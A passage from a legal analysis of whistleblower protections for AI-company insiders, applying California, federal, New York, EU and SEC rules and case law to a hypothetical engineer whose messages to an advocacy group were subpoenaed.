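Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) advises companies that people dismissed after raising concerns about weak safeguards against AI risks may sue under section 1102.5. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that California law presumes retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. That presumption would not help the engineer, whose messages the company learned of a year later.

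### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. Its first six sponsors, including Grassley, were three Republicans and three Democrats. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee that day as its last action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In mid-October, the defense bill still had two versions, one passed by the House and one by the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

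The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect far more people than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and is not limited to developers of the largest models. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when AI seriously and specifically endangers the public or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with the authority to act.

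Gitau and colleagues argue that the phrase about an appropriate response forces the whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded badly to it. The company could point to almost any response as a defense. They also note that the bill leaves out violations of state law. An engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 would therefore also need to show a substantial danger to be sure of federal protection. The bill leaves another gap for researchers at outside testing organizations, because many work under agreements between their own employer and the AI company.

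Under the bill, a successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, which makes up roughly half of an engineer's median pay of $557,000 at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. The whistleblower also cannot seek these remedies anonymously, because the first step is a complaint to the Labor Department, which must notify everyone named in it, including the employer.

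A contract could not waive rights under the bill. But a company would not violate the bill merely by obstructing a report, because the bill lacks a rule like the SEC's against impeding reports in securities cases.

In 2026 members of Congress also proposed a broader AI bill, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that includes whistleblower protections. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk drops the requirement that all the harm come from a single incident. But the draft could override state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If it overrode SB 53's transparency rules, California employees would lose the right to report violations of them.

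The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill, and there were two other proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator could matter to insiders even without new whistleblower rights, because it would be a "federal authority" to which covered employees could report under SB 53, and it could block the model they reported.

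### New York

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower chapter like California's, so New York insiders depend mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

That older statute is stronger in some ways. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as violations of law. The Institute notes that the danger can be to a single person. Section 740 also defines retaliation to include acts that would harm a former employee's current or future employment. But it protects reports only to a supervisor or a public body, so it would not protect the engineer's messages to the advocacy group either.

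### European rules on confidentiality

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. It covers employees, former employees, contractors and people working for suppliers. Breaches of the AI Act came within its scope on August 2, 2026. The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, which gave people a confidential channel, but before August the directive did not protect them from retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act alone. It might still have protected them if the same facts also breached EU law in another area, such as product safety.

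The directive bars anyone who receives a report through an official channel from disclosing the whistleblower's name, or information that could reveal it, beyond the staff who handle the report, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. It makes an exception where EU or national law requires disclosure in an official investigation or a court case, including to protect the rights of the accused, and the requirement is necessary and proportionate. The whistleblower must normally be warned in advance and given written reasons, unless the warning would endanger the investigation or the case, whereas American subpoena rules give the engineer no such warning.

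The directive also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified. Member states must penalize anyone who hinders a report, retaliates, breaches the duty of confidentiality or brings "vexatious proceedings" against a whistleblower. Each country sets its own penalties, so their deterrent effect varies.

Unlike the American laws, the directive can protect people who go public. They qualify if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They also qualify if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or had little prospect of success. The preamble mentions disclosure to the media and civil society organizations, but the directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain. A court might not count a private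 message to an advocacy group as public disclosure until the group publishes it.

### The engineer's case under these laws

If the engineer's job was to test models for dangerous capabilities, the engineer would probably have been a covered employee under SB 53.

California law may not protect the engineer, who left the company before contacting the group. SB 53 protects "an employee" and doesn't mention former ones. The engineer could cite Robinson v. Shell Oil (1997), in which the US Supreme Court read "employees" in a federal discrimination law to include former employees, because otherwise a company could punish people after they left by giving them bad references. The argument is reasonable, but a California court would not have to accept it. The federal bill, New York's section 740 and the EU directive explicitly cover former workers.

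The content of the messages might qualify under several of these laws. The shortened tests could breach the company's framework under SB 53, or pose a substantial danger under the federal bill or New York law. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, so skipping tests could breach it.

The engineer's case fails in the United States because messages to an advocacy group are not a protected disclosure under New York's section 740, the federal bill or either California law, no matter how serious the danger was or how carefully the engineer described it. If the company acted only because of those messages, it could also learn the engineer's name and refuse to do business with the engineer's next employer without breaking any of these laws.

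European law is more promising, but perhaps only in theory. An engineer working in San Francisco under a California contract would struggle to claim European protection against an American employer. The Supreme Court also held in Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale (1987) that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, though judges should take foreign interests into account.

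If the engineer had also sent the same account to California's attorney general while still at the company, that report would be a protected disclosure. The engineer would have a claim if the company found the report in the group's inbox and retaliated because of it. It is less clear whether the subpoena itself can be retaliation.

SB 53 does not define "retaliates". California's Supreme Court held in Yanowitz v. L'Oréal (2005), a discrimination case, that retaliation must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment, and a state appeals court soon applied that test to section 1102.5. A subpoena served on someone else, a year after the engineer left, does not obviously affect the engineer's employment. New York's wording would help the engineer more, because being named could harm a former employee's prospects. The federal bill forbids employers to "harass" or otherwise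 discriminate in the terms of "post-employment", even indirectly. That leaves more room to argue that the subpoena is retaliation, but doesn't settle the question.

The engineer would also have to show that the company served the subpoena because of the protected report. The company would answer that it wanted evidence about the investor's funding. Its case would be strongest if it had neither known nor suspected that anyone had reported it to the attorney general, since it could hardly have been retaliating in that case. The engineer would have a much better argument if the company served the subpoena to find out who had reported it, but proving that motive would probably require the company's internal messages.

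SB 53's ban on silencing policies does not fit well either, because a single subpoena is not a rule, policy or contract. An internal policy of subpoenaing any group that employees confide in might come closer, but it would deter people from talking to those groups, while SB 53 protects only reports to the recipients it lists.

OpenAI served its 2025 subpoenas before SB 53 took effect, so they did not test these protections. One went to Encode, a sponsor of the bill according to the California Assembly, and demanded documents about the bill's whistleblower protections.

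### Why litigation conduct is hard to punish

Even if a court accepted that a subpoena could be retaliation, two doctrines might block a lawsuit over it. The first is California's litigation privilege, in section 47(b) of the Civil Code. It protects people from liability for what they communicate in a legal proceeding, unlike privileges that let someone withhold documents. In Silberg v. Anderson (1990), the California Supreme Court applied it to any communication that a participant makes in a proceeding to further the aims of the litigation, if the communication is logically connected to the case. The privilege applies even if the participant acted with malice. It exists so that people can use the courts without fearing another lawsuit about how they did so.

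The litigation privilege blocks even a claim for abuse of process, which would otherwise fit a subpoena served for an improper purpose. The main exception is malicious prosecution, a claim against someone who brought a baseless lawsuit out of malice. The engineer could not bring that claim, because the company has subpoenaed the group but has not sued the engineer.

Two limits on the privilege may help the engineer. First, it covers only communications, so it would not cover a company's decision to fire someone whose name it learned through a subpoena. Second, the California Supreme Court recognized in Action Apartment Association v. City of Santa Monica (2007) that the privilege can yield to a more specific statute that would otherwise be significantly or wholly inoperable. The engineer could argue that SB 53 is such a statute. The company would answer that SB 53 still works against firings,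 demotions and silencing contracts without reaching subpoenas, and it would probably win that argument.

The second doctrine, Noerr-Pennington, is federal. It is named after two 1960s antitrust cases in which the Supreme Court held that companies could lobby the government together even if they meant to hurt competitors. It rests on the First Amendment right to petition the government, and the Court extended it to lawsuits in 1972. The Ninth Circuit has since applied the doctrine outside antitrust law. In Freeman v. Lasky, Haas & Cohler (2005), the Ninth Circuit used the doctrine to protect conduct in discovery because it was incidental to a party's case.

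Sham litigation loses this protection. Under Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993), a lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning no reasonable litigant could expect it to succeed, and its real purpose is to harm someone through the process itself. A court considers motive only after finding the case baseless. The Supreme Court designed this test for whole lawsuits, so it is unclear how it applies to one subpoena within a legitimate case. The company will argue that its defense against the investor is reasonable and that the protection therefore covers everything it does in discovery. The engineer will argue that a judge should assess the subpoena separately, and that a demand for messages unrelated to the investor is baseless.

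The litigation privilege is state law, so it could block a claim under SB 53 but not one under a federal whistleblower act. A defendant could raise the Noerr-Pennington doctrine against either claim.

Labor law offers some support for the engineer. In Guess?, Inc. (2003), a lawyer for the clothing company asked an employee at a deposition to name colleagues who attended union meetings. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on union organizing, found the question illegal. Under its test, a question must be relevant and must not have an illegal objective, and the employer's need for the answer must outweigh the employees' interest in confidentiality. A statute that protects workers can therefore limit discovery. But SB 53 gives covered employees no right to confide in an outside group comparable to the well-established right in labor law to organize in confidence.

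An engineer who sues in California state court to challenge a subpoena also takes a financial risk. The state's anti-SLAPP law, written largely to protect critics from lawsuits that punish people for speaking or petitioning, lets a defendant ask a judge to dismiss such a claim early. If the company won that motion, the engineer would normally have to pay its legal fees for it.

Both doctrines limit only lawsuits over litigation conduct, so the judge in the original case can still cancel or narrow the subpoena. SB 53 may be most useful to the advocacy group as support for a motion to quash. The group could argue that California has recognized the public value of safety reports and the chilling effect of punishing people who make them. A judge could give that argument some weight when balancing the company's need against the harm of disclosure, but would not have to, because SB 53 creates no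 privilege for the group to claim.

A company may not fire an employee for a protected report, no matter how it learned of the report. No court appears to have decided whether serving a subpoena can itself violate SB 53. The table applies each law to the engineer's messages to the advocacy group.

| Law | Does it cover a former safety researcher? | Could the content qualify? | Does it cover telling an advocacy group? | Does it reach the subpoena? |
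|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Unclear, because it mentions only "an employee" | Yes, if the tests breached the company's framework or the danger was catastrophic | No | Probably not, and the litigation privilege may block a claim |
| Section 1102.5 (California) | Unclear for acts by the former employer | Yes, if the engineer reasonably suspected a violation of law | No | Probably not, for the same reasons |
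| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if the company responded inadequately to a substantial danger | No | Arguable, but Noerr-Pennington may block a claim |
| Section 740 (New York) | Yes | Yes, if the danger was substantial and specific | No | Arguable, but Noerr-Pennington may block a claim |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, though probably not for work in the United States | Yes, if the tests breached the AI Act | Possibly, if the conditions for public disclosure are met | Courts can order disclosure, normally after warning the whistleblower |

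## The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws apply only after an employer has punished someone. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids obstructing a report to the agency even if nobody has been punished for making one. In 2017 the SEC enforced the rule against a company that had tried to find out who reported it. But the rule protects only contact with the SEC about securities violations, and it probably doesn't bar an ordinary subpoena.

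### What each part of the rule covers

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the agency adopted the rule a year later. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities law violation. The rule's one example is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

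"No person" covers privately held companies and people who have no employees. According to the SEC (2022), an employee of NS8, a fraud-detection startup, told its co-founder David Hansen in 2019 that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. Hansen then limited the employee's access to NS8's computer systems, and the SEC fined him $97,000. The law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2022) pointed out that NS8 was privately held. OpenAI was therefore subject to the rule in 2024 even though it was not publicly traded.

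The term "individual" is just as broad. The SEC has brought cases over restrictions on clients, investors and former staff, so having left the company would not exclude the engineer in the example, though it might under SB 53.

Rule 21F-17 does not define "impede". In a retaliation case, an employee has to show that they made a report, that they were harmed, and that the two are linked. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC has to show only that a company did something that gets in the way of reporting, which can happen before anyone has anything to report. The law firm Freshfields notes in *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) that the rule requires neither harm nor deterrence.

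The rest of the wording narrows the rule considerably. The rule covers only actual or potential communication with SEC staff, so it doesn't prohibit an action that only discourages people from talking to journalists or advocacy groups. The communication must also concern a violation of securities law, though the violation need only be "possible". The rule exempts agreements about information from the legal representation of a client, which lets a company hold its own lawyers to their duty of confidentiality.

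### Penalties without a silenced employee

Nearly all the best-known cases concern contracts.

| Year | Company | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | KBR, an engineering contractor | Witnesses in internal investigations signed a statement warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval | $130,000 |
| 2017 | BlackRock, an asset manager | Departing employees gave up their right to SEC whistleblower awards | $340,000 |
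| 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities, a broker | Clients who accepted settlements could answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million |
| 2024 | Seven companies, including Equifax | Employees gave up their right to awards | More than $3 million in total |
| 2026 | Foot Locker, a shoe retailer | Departing employees gave up their right to awards | $148,000 |

KBR was the first company the SEC penalized under the rule, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The SEC did not know of any KBR employee whom the statement had kept from reporting.

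The SEC objects to agreements that make employees waive whistleblower awards because they weaken the incentive to report, even if employees remain free to do so. A whistleblower whose information leads to a successful case can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, and that prospect persuades some people to take the risk. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the company's agreements expressly allowed former employees to file charges with the SEC, and the agency was unaware of anyone who had stayed silent because of the waiver or of any attempt to enforce it. The SEC still found a violation because about 148 people had given up possible awards in exchange for severance pay.

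The penalties are mostly small. Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement, and its total penalty was about a quarter of the median pay that Anthropic engineers have reported. BlackRock paid less than $340 for each of the more than 1,000 people who signed. J.P. Morgan Securities paid about $50,000 for each of at least 362 clients, but its agreements restricted contact with the SEC itself.

The SEC has used the rule much less since the start of 2025. Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the first in about 16 months and the first under the current chair, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The agency has also filed fewer enforcement actions overall, with 348 in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026) compared with 583 two years earlier. Awards to whistleblowers fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $60 million in fiscal 2025, when the agency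 also lost 17% of its staff, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden. But the SEC still grants awards. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, counted fourteen award orders in the last nine days of September 2026.

Law firms interpret the Foot Locker case differently. Freshfields thinks the SEC is bringing fewer cases overall but still "over-enforces" the rules its whistleblower program depends on, though one small settlement is weak evidence for that. Debevoise expects the SEC to be less active but to keep pursuing language that its staff considers clearly illegal, which fits the record better. An agency with those priorities is unlikely to bring its next case over a subpoena, because such a case would raise many legal doubts.

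### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff went much further than Foot Locker's. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, people who signed could never criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing equity they had already earned. Such terms seem to have been common since 2017, but the secrecy clause kept the public from learning about them.

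Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, although the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. He disclosed this online in May, and Vox published an investigation of the agreements six days later. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual. The ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in place, and Kokotajlo noted that he was still bound by the one he had signed when he joined.

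In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained their letter, they said the company made staff waive whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. If they described the agreements correctly, they had a strong case, because BlackRock had already paid a penalty for an award waiver and KBR had paid one for requiring its lawyers' approval.

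AIWI found no public disclosure of any SEC action on the complaint. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and dropped the matter, or it may still be investigating. Under the five-year limit on civil penalties, it has until 2029 to seek them over agreements signed in spring 2024.

A fine might not have hurt OpenAI much. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 each, the penalty would be about $500,000, less than a third of the equity that Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. Public embarrassment worked faster, since OpenAI began backing down within days of the Vox article, before anyone had filed the complaint.

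### HomeStreet's search for a whistleblower

The SEC's case against HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, is much closer to the engineer's problem because it involved an attempt to identify someone. HomeStreet used an accounting method that was allowed only while certain investments passed a regular test. The SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017) found that staff had altered a figure 64 times to get a passing result. In October 2014, three treasury employees refused to make another alteration and went to human resources. They also told an executive, whom the SEC called Executive A, and all four pressed senior managers for an independent investigation. HomeStreet investigated and disclosed the errors in November, and all four had left by the following June.

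In April 2015, SEC staff asked HomeStreet for documents about the accounting. The company assumed that a whistleblower might be behind the request and tried to find out who it was. Only one of the three employees still worked there. A senior executive asked him whether he had gone to the SEC and, when he said no, whether he knew who had. When that employee later resigned, a second senior executive said in the exit interview that he thought he knew who was responsible. The second executive then called in Executive A and asked him the same questions. Executive A said that he was not the whistleblower and did not know who was.

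After Executive A left, the SEC's staff asked him for information, and he hired a lawyer. HomeStreet had agreed to advance his legal costs within 20 days of receiving each invoice. On October 23, 2015, with the July and August invoices unpaid, the company's lawyer suggested that the agreement might not entitle Executive A to the money if he had been a whistleblower. Later that day, the company's lawyer emailed that there was "no need to debate" the point if Executive A's lawyer would confirm that his client stood by his denial and that he himself knew of no facts to the contrary.

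Executive A's lawyer refused on October 27. He warned that denying someone legal costs because they had communicated with the SEC would almost certainly violate Rule 21F-17. The company's lawyer asked for confirmation twice more that day but got none. HomeStreet paid the invoices in full on October 28. It also paid legal costs for several other witnesses, but didn't ask any of them whether they had reported the company.

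The SEC found that HomeStreet had violated the rule by trying to identify a suspected whistleblower, including by suggesting that it could withhold the legal fees. The SEC knew of no one who had kept quiet as a result. HomeStreet paid $500,000, but that sum also covered the accounting violations and a severance agreement that waived whistleblower awards, so we can't tell how much of it was for the search. In the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), Jina Choi, who ran the agency's San Francisco office, said that companies that focus on finding a whistleblower are "severely missing the point".

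A company can therefore break the rule, at least in the SEC's view, without identifying a whistleblower. The agency never confirmed that HomeStreet had one. It also found a violation despite recording HomeStreet's innocent-sounding explanation that the company wanted to understand what the SEC was investigating.

It is less clear whether the questions alone would have been enough. The SEC relied on them together with the pressure over fees, and it did not discuss whether an executive may simply ask an employee, "Was it you?" The case also settled, so no judge tested the SEC's interpretation. HomeStreet neither admitted nor denied the findings, which bind nobody else. And HomeStreet approached its own current and former staff in private, while the company in the example has sent a legal demand to an outside group.

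### When a lawsuit broke the rule

One federal judge has held that filing a lawsuit can itself violate the rule. Collector's Coffee, a startup planning an online marketplace for collectibles, raised nearly $30 million from about 200 investors. In 2017, two of them accused the company and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, of fraud. They settled for the return of their $1.5 million and promised not to initiate contact with the SEC. According to *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al* (Marrero, 2025), when the agency's staff approached them, they cited the settlement and refused to answer voluntarily. They cooperated only after the SEC subpoenaed them. The company then sued them for breach of contract, although the settlement expressly allowed them to comply with a subpoena.

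The suit did not proceed because the company never managed to serve it on the investors. But in an earlier ruling, *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, Marrero (2021) had found the company and Kontilai liable under Rule 21F-17. They had made investors sign the agreements, sued to enforce them and told other investors about the lawsuit. Marrero described this last step as advertising the lawsuit to chill further communication.

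Collector's Coffee argued that the litigation privilege protected it, but the magistrate judge, Gorenstein (2021), wrote in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc., et al* that the company had not cited any case in which that privilege blocked a federal claim. The company also invoked the First Amendment. According to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule*, Marrero rejected that argument because the promise of silence was void, which made a lawsuit to enforce it a sham with no constitutional protection.

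The company's other argument, that the SEC had no power to adopt the rule, may be stronger. The whistleblower section of Dodd-Frank expressly forbids only retaliation by employers and does not mention impeding. It lets the SEC write rules to implement "the provisions of this section", and an article in the National Law Review argues that a rule barring anyone from impeding whistleblowers does not implement any of those provisions. The article suggests that the rule would let the SEC charge an airline for canceling a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with the agency. Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* calls the rule "outrageously broad".

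Marrero answered that the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information, according to JD Supra's *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, so the agency could protect investors as well as employees. His reading is sensible, but he is a trial judge whom other judges need not follow, and a better-argued challenge than Kontilai's might succeed. Gorenstein had only assumed that the rule was valid, because he found the company's argument "hopelessly unclear". He also mentioned the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The Court had already rejected the SEC's broad reading of "whistleblower" elsewhere in the same section in Digital Realty (2018).

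Few companies have fought the SEC over the rule in court, because settling is cheap, so the SEC's own orders are the main guide to what the rule means. After the security company Brink's settled a case under the rule, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objected, warning the agency against using settlements to obtain compliance with requirements it has no authority to impose (Peirce, 2022).

### Could a subpoena be an "action to impede"?

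Suppose the engineer talked to the advocacy group and also told the SEC that the company had misled investors about its safety tests. The company then subpoenas the group in its lawsuit with the former investor.

The argument that this violates the rule begins with the rule's words "any action". Serving a subpoena is an action, and in HomeStreet's case the SEC treated an attempt to identify a suspected whistleblower as impeding. Acting through lawyers is no defense, since HomeStreet's lawyer pressed Executive A's lawyer. Acting in court is no defense either, if Marrero was right about Collector's Coffee. The SEC could point to colleagues who might now hesitate to talk to its staff, and would not have to prove that the engineer had stopped.

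The company has several good responses. It asked for the engineer's messages with an advocacy group, not for anything sent to the SEC, and it may not have known that the engineer had contacted the agency. Unlike HomeStreet, it had a real lawsuit for which it needed evidence about the investor's funding. The company could also still claim First Amendment protection under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, because its subpoena was part of a genuine case and did not seek to enforce an illegal promise, as Collector's Coffee did in court.

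Timing might help the company too. Peirce (2022) dissented from the SEC's decision to fine Hansen in *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Highlighting Whistleblower-Related Rules* (2022), the NS8 employee had filed a tip a month before Hansen acted, so Hansen could not have hindered it, and the SEC had no evidence that he knew about it. The same reasoning would clear a company that served its subpoena after the engineer's report. But it would also have cleared HomeStreet, since the SEC was already investigating when the search began. A company could also still hinder a whistleblower after the first tip, because whistleblowers often talk to the SEC's staff for months afterward and exposure can end those conversations.

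The extent of a judge's involvement should also matter. Lawyers issue subpoenas themselves, so the court's authority behind a subpoena is weak evidence that the demand was proper. But if a judge has heard the group's objections and ordered it to comply, the SEC would have great difficulty arguing that the company broke the law by collecting the documents.

Whether the demand violates the rule could depend on its wording. A request for records of the investor's payments almost certainly doesn't. A request for "all communications between former employees and the SEC" might well violate it if the lawsuit has nothing to do with the SEC, especially if internal emails showed that the company wanted to know who had reported it. OpenAI's published requests to Encode fall between these two. They did not mention the SEC, but a demand for everything about OpenAI's governance would include any copy Encode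 had of an SEC complaint on that subject.

The rule gives individuals no express right to sue, so the engineer couldn't rely on it alone. The SEC would have to bring the case. Still, the group's lawyer could cite the rule in a letter to the company or in a motion to quash. Executive A's lawyer did little more than cite the rule in an email, and his client's bills were paid the next day.

### The SEC's own duty to keep a name secret

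Dodd-Frank also bars the SEC and its staff from disclosing information that could reasonably be expected to identify a whistleblower. This covers more than names, so it should protect details like the dates and departure status that identified the engineer in the privilege log.

The duty does not apply when the law requires the SEC to give the information to a defendant or respondent in a public proceeding that the SEC or certain other authorities brought. If the SEC sued the company for misleading investors and relied on the engineer's account, the company could be entitled to see that account to defend itself. An insider whose report leads to a case may therefore face a greater risk of exposure than one whose report the SEC sets aside.

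This exception does not mention private lawsuits. If the company subpoenaed the SEC for the engineer's tip in its dispute with the investor, the agency would have a strong reason to refuse. But it may share the tip with the Justice Department and other regulators. American agencies must generally keep it confidential, while foreign ones give whatever assurances of confidentiality the SEC considers appropriate.

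The duty binds only the government, so it does not protect a copy of the tip in the group's inbox.

### Securities violations, and Anthropic's listing

Neither the rule nor the confidentiality duty helps an insider whose concern has nothing to do with securities law. Even if the company misled investors about the shortened safety tests, the misstatement would have to be important enough to affect their decisions. Securities fraud can happen at private companies too, as it did at NS8, but they publish much less that an insider could compare with what the company actually does.

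An insider who goes to an intermediary first can also lose the financial reward that the rule is meant to protect. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He didn't give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way, and a federal appeals court held that he was not entitled to an award.

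Rule 21F-17 applies to everyone, so it already covered Anthropic before the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to AIWI, Anthropic had begun removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

The listing mainly increased the number of statements that an employee could report as false. A listed company must describe its business and main risks in a prospectus and then in regular public reports. If it wrote there that it tests every model for a month, and an engineer knew it tested them for only a week, the engineer might have a securities violation to report as well as a safety concern.

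Anthropic's employees also gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities violations or fraud on shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The act also requires a listed company's audit committee to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing. The listing changed little for an Anthropic engineer who confides in an advocacy group about a model's safety tests.

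## Financial cases on exposing a whistleblower's identity

Courts and regulators in finance have penalized companies for exposing a whistleblower, and in one case for trying unsuccessfully to identify one. But those whistleblowers had gone to the SEC or to the company's own board. An insider who confided only in a nonprofit is in a weaker position. If that insider's account becomes evidence in a securities lawsuit, a judge may well order the investors who relied on it to disclose the insider's name.

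### How Halliburton exposed Anthony Menendez

Anthony Menendez joined the energy services company Halliburton in 2005 to advise its staff on accounting. Within months he believed the company was recording some of its revenue improperly. His boss, the chief accounting officer, told him he was not a "team player". In November Menendez complained confidentially to the SEC. In February 2006 he emailed the same complaint to Halliburton's board from his work address, under his own name. The board's audit committee had promised to keep such complaints confidential, except when disclosure was "in the interests of the Company" or advisable for its legal defense.

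Four days later, the SEC told Halliburton to preserve documents about its accounting. The SEC didn't say who had complained, but the company's general counsel had seen the email to the board and guessed it was Menendez. He told Menendez's boss and others to keep their files because "the SEC has opened an inquiry into the allegations of Mr. Menendez". The boss forwarded that message to 15 people in Menendez's group, including Menendez. Colleagues began to avoid him. He went on paid leave and resigned that October. By then the SEC had closed its investigation without recommending any action.

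In *Halliburton, Incorporated v. LABR* (2014), the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a Labor Department board's finding that Halliburton illegally retaliated against Menendez under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by naming him in a notice telling staff to preserve documents. Halliburton had to send the notice, but it could have listed the accounting records without saying who had questioned them.

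An employer's action counts as retaliation under the act only if it is "materially adverse", meaning it might well dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Halliburton argued that an awkward atmosphere at work did not meet that standard. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, based on the facts of the case. Menendez had in effect accused the people who received the email of fraud, so they were bound to shun him. The email came from his boss, which could have looked like permission to treat him differently. Halliburton also judged employees partly on how well they worked with others, so ostracism could damage his career.

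Halliburton also said it had meant no harm. A Labor Department judge had accepted this, finding that the company wanted to show Menendez it was addressing his concerns. The appeals court held that Menendez did not have to prove a bad motive, only that his report contributed to the disclosure. It had, because the notice was about his report.

He received $30,000 for emotional distress and damage to his reputation, more than eight years after the email. The Labor Department judge had thought $1,000 would be enough. Even $30,000 is a small sum for a company of Halliburton's size, but the ruling that the act covers this kind of harm matters more than the amount. Whistleblowers whose employer exposes them without firing them may lose no pay, so they would receive nothing under a law that compensated only lost wages.

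In March 2015 the full court voted 8–7 against rehearing the Halliburton decision, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Rejects En Banc Rehearing of Halliburton Decision* (2015). Three judges wrote that the court's earlier cases treated neither disclosing a whistleblower's name nor ostracism as retaliation. Another court could follow Halliburton but limit it to its facts, and find that exposing a whistleblower in a less hostile setting was lawful.

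### Why a subpoena to an outsider is different

Halliburton already knew Menendez's name, or thought it did, and passed it on to his colleagues, while the company in the example is trying to obtain information it doesn't have. If its lawyers learn from the advocacy group's messages that the engineer described the shortened safety tests, and tell nobody else, the engineer won't face hostility from colleagues. The fear of exposure might still deter the next engineer from talking to an advocacy group, but the Halliburton test is whether people would be deterred from making a protected report, and telling an advocacy group is not one.

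The engineer had also left the company. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment". The Fifth Circuit declined to decide whether that covers harm outside work, because everything that happened to Menendez was connected with his job. A subpoena in someone else's lawsuit would raise that question.

The precedent would help more if the engineer still worked at a listed AI company and had reported to the SEC as well as the group. Suppose the company obtained the group's messages by subpoena and a manager then told the engineer's team who had gone to the SEC. The subpoena might be lawful, but the manager's announcement would closely resemble what Halliburton did. The notices that AI companies must send staff when they expect a lawsuit can expose a whistleblower in the same way. A notice asking for "documents about the concerns raised by" a named researcher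 identifies that person to everyone who receives it.

### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

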